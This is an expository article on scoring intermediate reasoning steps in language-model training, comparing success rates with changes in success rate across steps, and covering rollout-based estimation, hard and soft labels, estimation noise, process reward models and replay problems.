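# Credit for Intermediate Reasoning Steps: Success Rates and Differences in Success Rate

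## What has to be scored: steps, answers and success rates

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a long sequence contributed to a result that comes only at the end. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Marvin Minsky's 1961 remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The problem now also arises in training large language models. A model works through a mathematics problem in dozens or hundreds of lines, a program checks the final answer, and whoever trains the model wants to know which lines to encourage.

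One family of methods scores a reasoning step using the probability of reaching the correct answer. To estimate this probability at a given point in a solution, a model continues from there many times, and the success rate is the fraction of continuations that end in the correct answer. A step's score can be the success rate after it or the change in success rate from before the step to after it. These scores are useful in training and in search, where a program generates several candidate continuations and keeps the best.

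### Solutions as sequences of steps

A *step* is one unit of a written solution, usually a line or a short passage, that counts as a single action. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. A language model produces *tokens*, fragments of text about the size of a short word, and some researchers assign credit to each token separately. Lines are far fewer than tokens and easier to read. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to write one step per line so that a program could separate the steps easily. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, compute one credit value per step and give it to every token in that step, which saves computation.

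The *prefix* is the problem together with all steps so far. A *policy* is the language model regarded as a rule for choosing what comes next. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the policy maps the prefix to a next step. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation and samples one, so the same prefix can lead to a different next step on a second try. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard reinforcement learning terms, calling the prefix the *state* and the step the *action*.

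The *outcome reward* is 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, a program can usually assign this reward. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can check them by comparing two strings. The intermediate steps have no answer key. A reward for an individual step is a *process reward*, and a model that predicts a score for each step is a *process reward model* (PRM).

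### One reward for many steps

A reward given only at the end does not show which steps earned it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chess player who receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but only when the game is over. The last move cannot deserve all the credit for a win, since the whole sequence of moves led to it. Written reasoning can be much longer than a chess game. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical solution at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, and the checker returns one number for the whole solution. Programming has the same difficulty. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, asks which design choice was essential when a program passes all its tests, which the test results alone cannot show.

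A score based only on the final answer can mislead in both directions. A solution may go wrong on its last line after forty correct ones. It may also reach the right answer despite a mistake, because a later line corrected it or two errors cancelled. To measure how common this second case is, Uesato and colleagues had people read solutions that ended in the right answer. For a model that started from a few worked examples and was then trained only on final answers, 19.8% of those solutions contained at least one wrong step. This figure is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. It falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree on the error and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

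Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after each step for part of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and found that most steps hardly changed it. In one solution they reproduce, a single step supplies the key idea, and the model always finishes correctly from there. The outcome reward is the same for that step as for the nearby steps that made little difference.

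### Success rates and their changes

A policy produces a *rollout* by sampling the rest of a solution from a given prefix. The *success rate* of a prefix is the probability that a specified policy, continuing from that prefix, reaches a correct final answer. We write p_0 for the success rate when the prefix contains only the problem, and p_k for the success rate after step k. Researchers estimate success rates from a batch of rollouts or train a model to predict them.

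A success rate depends on both the prefix and the policy, so the policy has to be named. From the same prefix, a strong model may succeed nine times in ten and a weak one once in ten. The *base policy* is the model one is training or searching with. The success rates below are for the base policy, though one can also measure them for a different model, called a *prover policy*.

Two ways of scoring step k follow at once:

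- The *absolute score* is the success rate after the step, p_k.
- The *step difference* is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it, d_k = p_k − p_(k−1).

Suppose a model attempts a problem that it solves four times in ten. In one attempt it writes six steps, with these (illustrative) success rates:

| Step k | What the step does | Success rate after it, p_k | Step difference, d_k |
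|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (problem only) | 0.40 | |
| 1 | Sets up the right equation | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 2 | Restates the problem | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 4 | Finds and fixes the slip | 0.65 | +0.45 |
| 5 | Completes the calculation | 0.95 | +0.30 |
| 6 | States the answer | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Step 2 is an *unproductive step*, meaning that it leaves the success rate unchanged. The error in step 3 sharply lowers the success rate to 0.20, but one rollout in five still ends correctly, for instance because the model corrects the error. After step 6, the model has given a correct answer and the outcome can no longer change, so the final success rate equals the outcome reward.

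The two scores rank these steps differently. By absolute score, the restatement (0.60) comes just behind the repair of the slip (0.65). By step difference, the repair ranks first of the six steps and the restatement scores zero, while the statement of the answer, which has the highest absolute score, ranks fourth.

Changes at least as large occur in real solutions. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a solution in which the model correctly noted that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. After that claim, the estimated success rate fell by 0.992, from near-certain success to near-certain failure. In a counting problem, the correct step of choosing 2 of the remaining 4 items raised the estimated rate by 0.430.

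### State value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has names for these quantities, and the research papers mostly use them. The *state value* V(s) is the average total reward that a policy collects from state s onward. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same average when the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after it. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the relative quality of an action, positive when the action leads to more reward than the policy averages from that state.

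The prefix after k steps is s_k, and step k is a_k. The only reward is a 0 or a 1 at the end, and it is not discounted for delay. V(s_k) is the average reward over continuations from s_k, so it equals the fraction that succeed, p_k.

Now take the action value of step k, written at prefix s_(k−1). Writing the step appends its text to the prefix and does nothing else. The model may have chosen the step by chance, but once it has chosen, only one next prefix is possible, namely s_k. No reward arrives on the way either. The chance of success after choosing a_k is therefore simply the chance of success from s_k:

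Q(s_(k−1), a_k) = V(s_k) = p_k

Subtracting the state value before the step gives the advantage:

A(s_(k−1), a_k) = p_k − p_(k−1) = d_k

The absolute score of a step is its Q-value, and the step difference is its advantage. Setlur and colleagues use this identity for whole steps, and Wang and colleagues derive it for single tokens.

The change in success rate across a step equals the step's advantage when the next state is just the previous text with the step appended. Zhang points out that a model acting as an agent, browsing the web or running tools, gets partly random responses from its environment. For example, a search query might find the needed document half the time, with a success rate of 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it does not. The action value of the query is then 0.5. If the success rate was also 0.5 before the query, the query's advantage is zero, yet the observed change is always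 either +0.3 or −0.3. The difference between adjacent success rates therefore reflects both the merit of the action and luck.

The success rate before a step is the average of the success rates after each step the policy might write next, weighted by how likely the policy is to write that step. For example, the success rate at the prefix just before the slip is 0.60. If the model makes that slip a fifth of the time, and its success rate then falls to 0.20, the success rates after its other possible steps must average 0.70. Step differences therefore average zero at every prefix, as long as the policy that writes the steps is also the one whose success rate is measured. A positive difference means that the step was better than the model's average step at that point, so the same step could score lower for a model that writes it routinely.

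### How credit enters training

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way of training a language model by reinforcement learning, raise the average reward by changing the probabilities of the steps that the model has sampled. With J for the average outcome reward, the direction of the change is:

∇J = average over sampled solutions of Σ_k w_k · ∇ log π(a_k | s_(k−1))

Here π(a_k | s_(k−1)) is the probability that the policy gives to step k at its prefix, and ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that a quantity grows fastest. Each step's log-probability is multiplied by a weight w_k, which is the step's credit. A positive weight makes the step more likely at that prefix, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight larger in magnitude has a stronger effect. The methods differ largely in what they use as the weight.

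The simplest choice is to weight every step by the total reward of the whole solution, as the REINFORCE method of 1992 does. Shen and colleagues refine this by counting only the *return from a step*, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end, since a step cannot influence earlier rewards. When the outcome reward is the only reward, this refinement changes nothing, because that reward comes at the end. Every step in the six-step solution then receives a weight of 1, including the arithmetic slip.

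The next refinement is to subtract a baseline from the weight. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so the model cannot make all of them more likely at once, and pushing every option with equal weight has no effect on average. Subtracting any number that depends only on the prefix therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and a good choice of number makes the update less noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. For the problem above, that average would be around 0.40, so each step of a correct solution gets about +0.60 and each step of a failed one about −0.40, before GRPO rescales the numbers. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training methods for language models still compute credit from complete solutions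 in this way. If the baseline is instead the state value at each prefix, the exact weight for a step becomes Q − V, which is called the advantage.

Over enough samples, a positive weight on an arithmetic slip in some solutions does not teach the model to make slips. Among solutions that share the same prefix and make the same slip, one in five succeeds, so their average outcome is 0.20. Subtracting the 0.60 success rate from before the slip gives an average credit of −0.40, exactly the step difference. Wang and colleagues prove the general result that outcome minus state value equals the advantage in expectation. But the averaging requires many samples from the same prefix, which long solutions hardly ever pass through twice, and any single solution gives the slip either too much credit or too much blame.

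### From human labels to success rates

The first step scores for this purpose came from people. In 2022, in what they call the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on answers with feedback on steps, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. A step was a major mistake if its content was incorrect or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Steps before the mark were labeled "correct" and the rest "incorrect", which yielded 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. In the six-step example, the mark falls on step 3, and steps 4 to 6 are also labeled incorrect, even the one that repairs the slip, because each label depends on whether everything so far is right.

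The same paper already contained a success-rate predictor, a second scoring model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers to predict, after every step, whether the finished solution would be correct. When they used each scorer to choose among sampled solutions, 14.8% of final answers were wrong with this scorer and 14.1% with the one trained on human step labels. To their surprise, the predictions of the scorer trained on final answers agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels. They warn that this agreement may be specific to their dataset.

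Lightman and colleagues collected human step labels on a much larger scale in 2023. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels (positive, negative or neutral) on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A process reward model trained on it picked a correct solution from a large pool for 78.2% of a representative set of MATH problems, well ahead of a model trained on outcomes. The drawback is that labelling requires people who can follow competition mathematics line by line.

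At the end of that year Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled steps without human annotators. They had a language model complete each partial solution eight times and labelled its last step according to whether the completions reached the known answer. They annotated about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Automating the work lowered the cost of labelling but also changed what a label means. A human annotator judges whether a step is right, whereas *Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A correct step can therefore score low if it leads the model into a calculation that it cannot finish.

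The change in success rate from one step to the next came into use in 2024, at first for finding errors. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the chance of success, then calculated the relative change, which is the step difference divided by the rate before the step. They treated a fall of more than half as a sign of an error. The slip in the example, from 0.60 to 0.20, is a fall of two thirds and would count. Their rule also labels every later step wrong, as the human annotation had done in 2022, so the repair again gets no credit.

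Three papers in October 2024 brought differences into the training signal. Kazemnejad and colleagues computed each step's advantage from fresh rollouts of the model in training and used it to weight the policy gradient. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) also subtracts neighbouring step scores, but in the opposite direction, so that each step receives its own score minus the next step's score. In the most general of the three proposals, Setlur and colleagues argued that the reward for a step should be its progress, meaning the change it makes in the probability of a correct final answer, and that this probability should be measured under a different policy from the model in training. By their account, process rewards from automatic labels had until then improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%, partly because of what the rewards measured.

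## Estimating the chance of success before and after a step

The six-step example gave the success rates, but in practice we have to estimate each one by sampling continuations and counting how many succeed. At the usual sample sizes, the margin of error is tolerable for a success rate, but it is often larger than the change in success rate across a single step.

### Rollouts from every prefix

The procedure starts by cutting the solution into steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, cut at blank lines. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, accept any run of tokens as a step and aim for about 16 pieces per solution, on the hypothesis that the cuts need not fall at meaningful places. From each prefix a model then samples K rollouts,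 and a program compares their final answers with the known one. The estimates are:

p̂_k = (correct rollouts from prefix k) / K

d̂_k = p̂_k − p̂_(k−1)

The same batch of rollouts estimates the chance of success after one step and before the next. The finished solution needs no rollouts because its outcome is already known. A solution of M steps therefore takes K × M rollouts, or 48 for six steps with K = 8. Later rollouts are shorter because less of the solution remains to write. If the steps are equally long, the 48 rollouts contain as much text as 28 full solutions.

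Eight is a common choice of K. *Math-Shepherd*, Luo and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all used it. Zhang and colleagues call eight completions "relatively crude" but doubt that more would be worth the extra compute.

### Hard labels and soft labels

The fraction p̂_k is called a *soft label* when it serves as the training target for a process reward model. *Math-Shepherd* also defined a *hard label*, which is 1 if any of the K rollouts reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. It trained its reward model on hard labels for convenience, because two words standing for "has potential" and "no potential" fit into ordinary language-model training without any change to the model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes the soft label as the mean of K zeros and ones and the hard label as their maximum.

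Taking the maximum changes the quantity being measured. A prefix with success rate p gets a positive hard label with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

which is the success rate of a model that is allowed K tries. With K = 8, a success rate of 0.10 gives a 57% chance of a positive label, and a rate of 0.20 gives 83%. The arithmetic slip in the example, from which the model recovers one time in five, would usually pass as a good step. More rollouts make this worse. At K = 32 the prefix with a rate of 0.10 gets a positive label 97% of the time.

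The effect appears when *Math-Shepherd* compares its labels with human labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels were 86% accurate at K = 4 but became less accurate as K grew, because of false positives, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. Reward models trained on hard and soft labels still performed about equally well.

Later comparisons of soft and hard labels gave conflicting results. Luo and colleagues found that a model trained on soft labels classified steps with 70.1% accuracy on a small test set, against 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on 3 million rollout-labelled examples. When they kept only the 1.5 million on which a second language model, acting as a judge, agreed about where the error was, hard labels performed clearly better. They also tried requiring more than one success in eight before calling a step correct, and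 performance fell as the threshold rose. They explain that they want to know whether a step is correct, and a soft label of 0.4 on a perfectly correct step makes that less clear.

The choice is easier for step differences, because the difference between two hard labels can only be −1, 0 or +1. A reward model trained on hard labels gives scores in between, but it learns to predict 1 − (1 − p)^K. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* subtracts neighbouring scores from such a model, trained with eight completions per step. Even if the model were perfect, a step that cut the success rate from 0.95 to 0.50 would lower its score only from 1.000 to 0.996, while a step that raised the rate from 0.02 to 0.10 would raise its score by 0.42. These differences don't measure differences in success rate, because they understate large changes near the top of the scale and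 exaggerate small ones near the bottom.

### How noisy a step difference is

Each rollout is a coin toss that succeeds with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of K rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). If the batches before and after a step are independent, their variances add:

standard error of d̂_k = √( [p_(k−1)(1 − p_(k−1)) + p_k(1 − p_k)] / K )

When p is near 0.5, both variances are about 0.25 and the standard error formula reduces to √(0.5/K), which gives 0.25 at K = 8, 0.16 at K = 20 and 0.05 at K = 200. It would take 800 rollouts per prefix for a change of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero.

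For the six-step solution with K = 8, the figures are:

| Step k | What the step does | True d_k | Standard error of d̂_k | Chance of a positive hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the right equation | +0.20 | 0.24 | 99.9% |
| 2 | Restates the problem | 0 | 0.24 | 99.9% |
| 3 | Makes an arithmetic slip | −0.40 | 0.22 | 83% |
| 4 | Finds and fixes the slip | +0.45 | 0.22 | over 99.9% |
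| 5 | Completes the calculation | +0.30 | 0.19 | over 99.9% |
| 6 | States the answer | +0.05 | 0.08 | (outcome known) |

Only the repair in step 4 has a difference in success rate more than two standard errors from zero. Setting up the equation is real progress, but its estimated difference is exactly zero in 14% of measurements and negative in another 14%. The restatement has a true difference of zero, but its estimate is exactly zero in only one in five measurements. In 44% of measurements, it receives a credit or a penalty of 0.25 or more, with the two equally likely.

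The estimate is unbiased, so a training run that averages over very many solutions can tolerate much of this noise. The noise is too great for a rule that acts on single estimates. For example, a program that marks the step with the largest fall in estimated success rate as the error will often pick a step whose batch of samples happened to contain unusually few successes.

Neighbouring differences also share an estimate, and with it an error. Write p̂_k = p_k + e_k. Then:

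d̂_k = d_k + e_k − e_(k−1)

d̂_(k+1) = d_(k+1) + e_(k+1) − e_k

The error e_k is added to the first difference and subtracted from the second, so it cancels when the differences are summed. It does not cancel when each step receives its own credit, because the policy gradient multiplies each difference by the gradient of a different step. Suppose that only three of eight rollouts succeed after the restatement, although the true rate is 0.60, and that the neighbouring estimates are exact. The estimate is then 0.375, so the restatement receives a credit of −0.225 and the slip that follows it receives −0.175. The true values are 0 and −0.40. The total is correct, but more than half of it is assigned to the restatement instead of the slip.

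### Spending rollouts where they matter

Equal batches are wasteful because the variance p(1 − p) is largest at a success rate of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) derives the best way to split a fixed budget of rollouts across whole problems. To minimise the total variance of the training gradients, each problem should get rollouts in proportion to its standard deviation, which can be estimated from past success counts. The same algebra applies to estimating success rates at prefixes, where a prefix at 0.5 should get about 2.3 times as many rollouts as one at 0.95. But nobody knows the rates in advance. A first batch of eight failures gives an estimated variance of zero, and a program that relied on this estimate would stop sampling from a prefix whose true rate may well be 0.10.

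Luo and colleagues save far more computation by not measuring most prefixes. Their method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. It samples eight rollouts from the midpoint. If at least one succeeds, the first half is treated as correct and the search moves to the second half. If all eight fail, the error is probably in the first half, so the search continues there. With 16 pieces, four tests locate the error using 32 rollouts, whereas testing every piece would take 128. For M pieces and K rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows with K log M rather than K × M.

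The search assumes that eight rollouts can reliably distinguish a zero success rate from a low one, but at a true rate of 0.10 all eight fail 43% of the time, which sends the search permanently into the wrong half. It also treats the first step from which the model no longer recovers as the error, so a mistake that leaves a success rate of 0.20 will usually not count. The search measures the success rate only at the steps it visits, so it can't always assign a change to a single step. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the estimates are 0.25 after four steps, 0.5 after six and 0 after seven. The fall of 0.5 belongs to step 7, but the data don't show how to divide the rise of 0.25 between steps 5 and 6.

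OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts. Each rollout is a complete solution, so OmegaPRM can search a failed one next, and the results for one problem grow into a tree of shared prefixes. It gives priority to wrong rollouts that start from prefixes with a high success rate, where the model made a mistake it usually avoids, and lower priority to very long ones. On the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels this way and 200,000 by testing every step. The 75-fold increase in labels somewhat overstates the gain in information, because labels from the same tree overlap heavily. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the 15 million.

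Setlur and colleagues use a related strategy to gather data for their *process advantage verifiers*, models that score a step by the change in a prover's success rate. They use part of the budget to find prefixes with a high success rate, then take wrong solutions that continue from those prefixes and look for the "first pit", the first step after which the estimated rate is zero. They add every prefix up to the pit to the training data and run many more rollouts from each to improve its estimate. This worked better than sampling solutions at random, especially when there were few solutions to start from. The true success rate after a pit is not always zero, because even with 20 rollouts, a prefix with a rate of 0.05 produces no success 36% of the time.

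Setlur and colleagues used the same experiments to test whether a budget should go into more solutions, which cover more kinds of step, or more rollouts per prefix, which make each label more accurate. They trained verifiers on different mixes and compared them by the accuracy of beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best-scoring ones. Coverage mattered more than label accuracy when the budget was small, but less when it was large. For each base policy, their final recipe uses more than 300,000 labelled prefixes with 20 rollouts each, which comes to at least 6 million rollouts.

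### Predictors in place of rollouts

Running this many rollouts is practical once, to label a dataset, but search and training would need new rollouts for every candidate step. Kazemnejad and colleagues do run them during training. Most systems instead train a model on the labelled prefixes to predict the success rate in a single pass.

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters to predict the success rate from a given prefix, using a cross-entropy loss. With soft labels, the prediction that minimises this loss is the average label for the prefix, which is its success rate. Because the model also learns from similar prefixes, a good predictor can be more accurate than any one label, which is estimated from 20 rollouts. The difference for a step is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. Because the labels were unevenly spread, Setlur and colleagues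 drew training examples equally from those with labels below 0.5 and those with labels at or above it. This gives the model enough examples of both kinds but should also shift its predictions for borderline prefixes toward the rarer kind.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) also trains on soft labels, from about 200,000 solutions, arguing that estimates near 0.5 are uncertain evidence and should affect the model less, as they do with soft labels. But a rate near 0.5 can be estimated precisely. Four successes in eight attempts and 400 in 800 give the same label, and therefore the same loss for a given prediction, although the second estimate is more certain.

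Averaging over more rollouts reduces sampling error, but resampling can't remove a trained model's error, because the model gives the same prefix the same wrong score every time. The effect on the difference in success rate across a step depends on whether the prefixes before and after it share the error. If the model overrates every prefix of a problem by 0.10, the error cancels in the subtraction and the differences are exact. If it misjudges each prefix independently, by a typical 0.10, the differences are off by a typical 0.14. Most true differences are close to zero, so errors of that size can be larger than the differences themselves.

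Researchers have not settled how accurate predictors are in practice. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its associated process reward model on 23 problems. The scores approximated success rates poorly and became less reliable deeper into the reasoning. Part of the mismatch may come from the labels, since Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen reward models on filtered hard labels to predict correctness. Setlur and colleagues trained their predictors on soft labels and found that the final outcome became easier to predict as a solution went on, but they still say that fitting error sets an upper limit on their method's performance.

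### What the estimate assumes

A step difference is a causal claim: that this step, compared with what the model would otherwise have written there, changed the chance of success by a certain amount. Zhang's survey of credit assignment sets out when rollouts support such a claim. It defines credit as a contrast between the actual step a and a reference step a′:

Δ = average of [ R(continuing after a) − R(continuing after a′) ]

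Here R is the outcome reward. If the reference is drawn from the policy's choices at that prefix, Δ is the step difference d_k. The value of Δ depends on the reference, so the slip in the example scores −0.40 against the policy's average step and −0.50 against the average of the steps that avoid the slip.

The survey first shows that the measured average is an unbiased estimate of Δ if the experimenter restores the same state before both steps, both steps are possible from that state, and both branches then use the same continuing policy, length limit, checker and treatment of randomness. Using the same random numbers in both branches may change the variance but not the quantity estimated.

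These conditions are easy to break by accident. If p_(k−1) comes from last week's version of the model and p_k from today's, the difference also reflects a week of training. If every rollout gets 2,000 new tokens regardless of prefix length, solutions continued from later prefixes have a larger total token budget, so success rates can rise along a solution even if no step deserves credit for the increase.

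The continuing policy, the model that completes the solutions, also affects label quality. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of the noise in rollout labels to this model's limits. In *Math-Shepherd*, larger completing models gave better labels, and a model trained without the questions under test gave much worse labels. Those worse labels may still have been good estimates of the weaker model's own success rate.

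The survey's second result shows what can go wrong without a restored state. Imagine an agent whose environment contains a hidden fair coin. The transcript before the decision always reads the same. The agent takes action 1 when the coin shows 1 and action 0 when it shows 0, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds produce exactly these records:

- Action 1 always works, and action 0 works only when the coin shows 0. On average, action 1 raises the chance of success by 0.5.
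- Action 0 always works, and action 1 works only when the coin shows 1. On average, action 1 lowers the chance of success by 0.5.

We cannot distinguish these worlds however many transcripts we collect, so text, actions and outcomes alone do not determine even the sign of the credit. We could determine it experimentally by resetting the environment with the coin showing 1, forcing action 0 and checking whether it fails. To use logs instead, we would have to assume that nothing hidden influences both the choice and the outcome, and that each action had some chance of being taken in every relevant state. The coin example violates the first assumption if we see only the text, and the second if we can also see the coin.

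### Noise from re-feeding a prefix

A written mathematics solution has no hidden variables, so the prefix seems to be the whole state. Most pipelines therefore restore a state by feeding the text back into the model. Zhang's survey distinguishes this from two stricter kinds of replay, resuming the model's exact internal state and restoring an external environment, and cites measurements from *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026).

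While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far. Feeding the same text back in recomputes these results in differently grouped batches, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Computer arithmetic gives slightly different sums when that order changes, so the next-token probabilities shift by a tiny amount. Where two tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the rollout then diverges.

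Matteson studied single tokens at such near-ties in GSM8K solutions. The credit of a token was the success rate after it minus the success rate after the best alternative, usually with four rollouts for each. Matteson computed every estimate three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored state and once from re-fed text. In the main experiment, the two runs from the stored state gave credits of different sign (positive, zero or negative) in 15.1% of cases. The run from re-fed text differed in sign from the first run in 33.8% of cases. Across six set-ups and three models, the disagreement rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher with re-fed text than with the stored state. Most disagreements were between zero and a non-zero value, and the rate of reversals between positive and negative ranged from 0.5% to 6.2%. When Matteson switched to software that fixes the order of arithmetic,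 all three runs gave identical results.

Re-feeding affects estimates of success rates less than the percentages suggest. The average shift was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With four rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference is already 0.35 when success rates are near 0.5, and switching a few tokens mostly just redraws part of the sample. Re-feeding has more effect on which tokens are selected as "critical". When these were defined as tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in size, the sets from re-fed and resumed runs overlapped by 68%, and even those from two resumed runs overlapped by only 84%. Matteson recommends repeating some measurements under nominally identical conditions and reporting how often they disagree. The evidence covers only near-tied tokens, in one dataset and with one inference program. Matteson also develops a tool for saving model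 states, but the paper's first recommendation is the arithmetic fix, which other people built.

### Why tools make it harder

Once a model can run programs, edit files or browse the web, the transcript no longer records the whole state. It may show that the agent opened a file without showing what else was on the disk. Feeding the transcript back restores the model's context but not the disk, database or web page, which the previous rollout may have altered. A snapshot of a virtual machine can restore files and running programs, but nobody can roll back a live website or a sent e-mail. Of the 42 papers that Zhang's survey examined in full, 19 propose mechanisms that explicitly address limited replay.

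The environment's replies can vary by chance even when a snapshot restores its state perfectly. To isolate an action's merit, an experimenter has to restore the state before it, repeat the action many times and average over the replies, which takes more computation. The survey cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Running eight rollouts from the start of every turn would take about 34 million tokens for one attempt at one task, even without repeating any actions.

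## Choosing between the success rate and the change in it

Once rollouts or a trained predictor have supplied the success rate before and after a step, there are still several ways to turn the two numbers into one score. Besides the absolute score and the step difference, two more scores appear in the literature:

- The *ratio* divides the rate after the step by the rate before it, p_k / p_(k−1). Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, used it to label training data for a process reward model.
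- The *mixed score* adds a weighted step difference to the absolute score, p_k + α d_k, where the experimenter picks the positive number α. Setlur and colleagues call their version the *effective reward*. They take the absolute score from the base policy and the difference from a prover policy.

The plain success rate and the mixed score had become common enough for *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) to use both as baselines for a new kind of step label.

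The table shows all four scores for the six-step example. For the mixed score, α is 1 and both parts come from the same policy.

| Step k | What the step does | Absolute score | Step difference | Ratio | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the right equation | 0.60 | +0.20 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Restates the problem | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
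| 4 | Finds and fixes the slip | 0.65 | +0.45 | 3.25 | 1.10 |
| 5 | Completes the calculation | 0.95 | +0.30 | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| 6 | States the answer | 1.00 | +0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

All four scores rank the slip last, but their rankings of the other steps mostly differ. The absolute score gives the restatement the same credit as setting up the equation. Although completing the calculation raised the success rate more than setting up the equation did (0.30 against 0.20), the ratio ranks the calculation lower because it started from a higher rate. The mixed score ranks the calculation first because that step raised the success rate a lot and brought it close to 1.

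### What each kind of step earns

By the definition of the step difference, p_k = p_(k−1) + d_k, so a step's absolute score is the success rate before the step plus the change the step made. Step 2 is a restatement and changes nothing, so its score of 0.60 comes entirely from the position it started in. Conversely, a good step from a poor position can get a low score. If an idea raises a model's chance of solving a hard problem from 0.05 to 0.25, its absolute score is 0.25, less than half the restatement's.

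The step difference gives the restatement a score of zero, with no penalty for the tokens and time it uses. These affect the success rate only if the solution is close to a length limit. Since step differences average zero at every prefix, the restatement scores the same as the average step and higher than any real attempt that lowers the rate. For example, a risky substitution that lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.45 scores −0.15, while restating the problem would have scored 0. Whether a model learns to pad its solutions under such a score also depends on how training adds up the scores.

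*Repetition* of an earlier line works the same way, except that the absolute score gives 0.60 for every copy. If the copies use up the room the model needs to finish, the success rate falls and the difference becomes negative.

The score for a *true but irrelevant fact*, such as the remark that 17 is prime in a problem about people's ages, depends on how the model responds to it. If the model ignores the remark in its rollouts, the difference in success rate is zero. If the remark leads the model to try number theory in some rollouts, the success rate drops and the step gets a negative difference, even though it is true.

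The slip in step 3 still earns 0.20 by absolute score. The repair in step 4 has a large difference because this model would rarely have made it. If the model reliably caught its own slips, the difference would give it little blame for the slip and little credit for the repair. For example, if the success rate after the slip were 0.55, the slip would score −0.05 and the repair +0.10.

Another case is a *dead end*. The model tries an approach that doesn't work (the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.45), spends a line on it (0.45 to 0.45) and gives it up (0.45 to 0.60). The differences are −0.15, 0 and +0.15. The absolute scores are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.60, so every step of the detour gets positive credit. If ruling out the approach made the model more likely to solve the problem, the rate after the last step would be above 0.60, and that step's difference would include the gain.

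Some steps that look like detours are necessary. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the example of an agent that has to leave its target page and visit a login page before it can post a comment. They use this to argue that a reward should measure progress as well as the chance of success, but the example is a stronger objection to scoring steps by distance to the target page. An agent that knows how to log in and return is more likely to succeed once it reaches the login page, so its absolute score is high and its step difference is positive.

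A *routine step from a strong position*, such as stating the answer in step 6, has the highest success rate in the solution, but its difference can't exceed what was left to gain, which here was 0.05. Even a brilliant step from a prefix with a success rate of 0.90 can't have a difference above +0.10.

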